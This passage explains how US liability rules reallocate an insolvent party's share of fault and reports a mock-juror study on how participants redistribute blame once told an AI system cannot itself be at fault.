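Other rules redistribute an insolvent party's share, usually in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised the solvent defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Under some of these rules, a victim who was partly at fault also bears part of the insolvent party's share. If the patient had 10% of the fault, the deployer 30% and the insolvent developer 60%, the patient would bear $2.5 million of a $10 million loss and the deployer would pay $7.5 million.

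A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that certain automated systems have influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not cover a case like the patient's. No US state has adopted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues, whereas the EU Directive applies it to software generally. Hazardous waste is a precedent for special treatment. Nevada and Oregon normally make defendants pay only their own shares but keep joint and several liability for some pollution cases, much as Superfund does.

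### How mock jurors divide the fault

All these rules begin with fault percentages, which juries in the United States often decide. Because an AI system is not a legal person, a jury cannot assign fault to it. Nguyen and colleagues tested where people put the blame instead.

In one study, 199 Americans recruited online each considered two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any fault.

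In the first round, 36% of participants who passed an attention check blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers in the manuscript case, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, their answers differed from one another.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | What the victim would recover from a $100,000 loss |
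|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

(The last column assumes that the victim's own share of fault reduces the award and that the defendants can pay.)

The first participant assigned the AI's share of the fault to the deployer, and the second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their own shares. The third assigned all of the AI's share and part of the deployer's to the victim and the user.

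Participants moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim, the user or both in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. That includes people like the second participant, who only scaled up their earlier answers. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, participants still shifted extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Nobody repeated the task without the new instruction, so some of those 26 answers may have changed for unrelated reasons.

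In a third round, some participants also learned about a rule with a threshold, where a small change in fault would greatly change the payment. Only about 4% of their answers crossed the threshold, compared with 2% in a group that learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant who had given the victim 50% of the fault, enough to bar any payment, reduced it to 49% while repeating the same reasons.

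Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting many jurors to invent fault. The rule would protect a victim when the user found at fault has no money. It would not help when the victim is blamed, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. It might also make a small company with 5% of the fault pay the whole award.

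These participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate together. The cases also left out a separate model developer, because Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares mostly by contract. The results therefore do not show whether jurors would put 70% of the fault on a developer whose model was inside another company's app.
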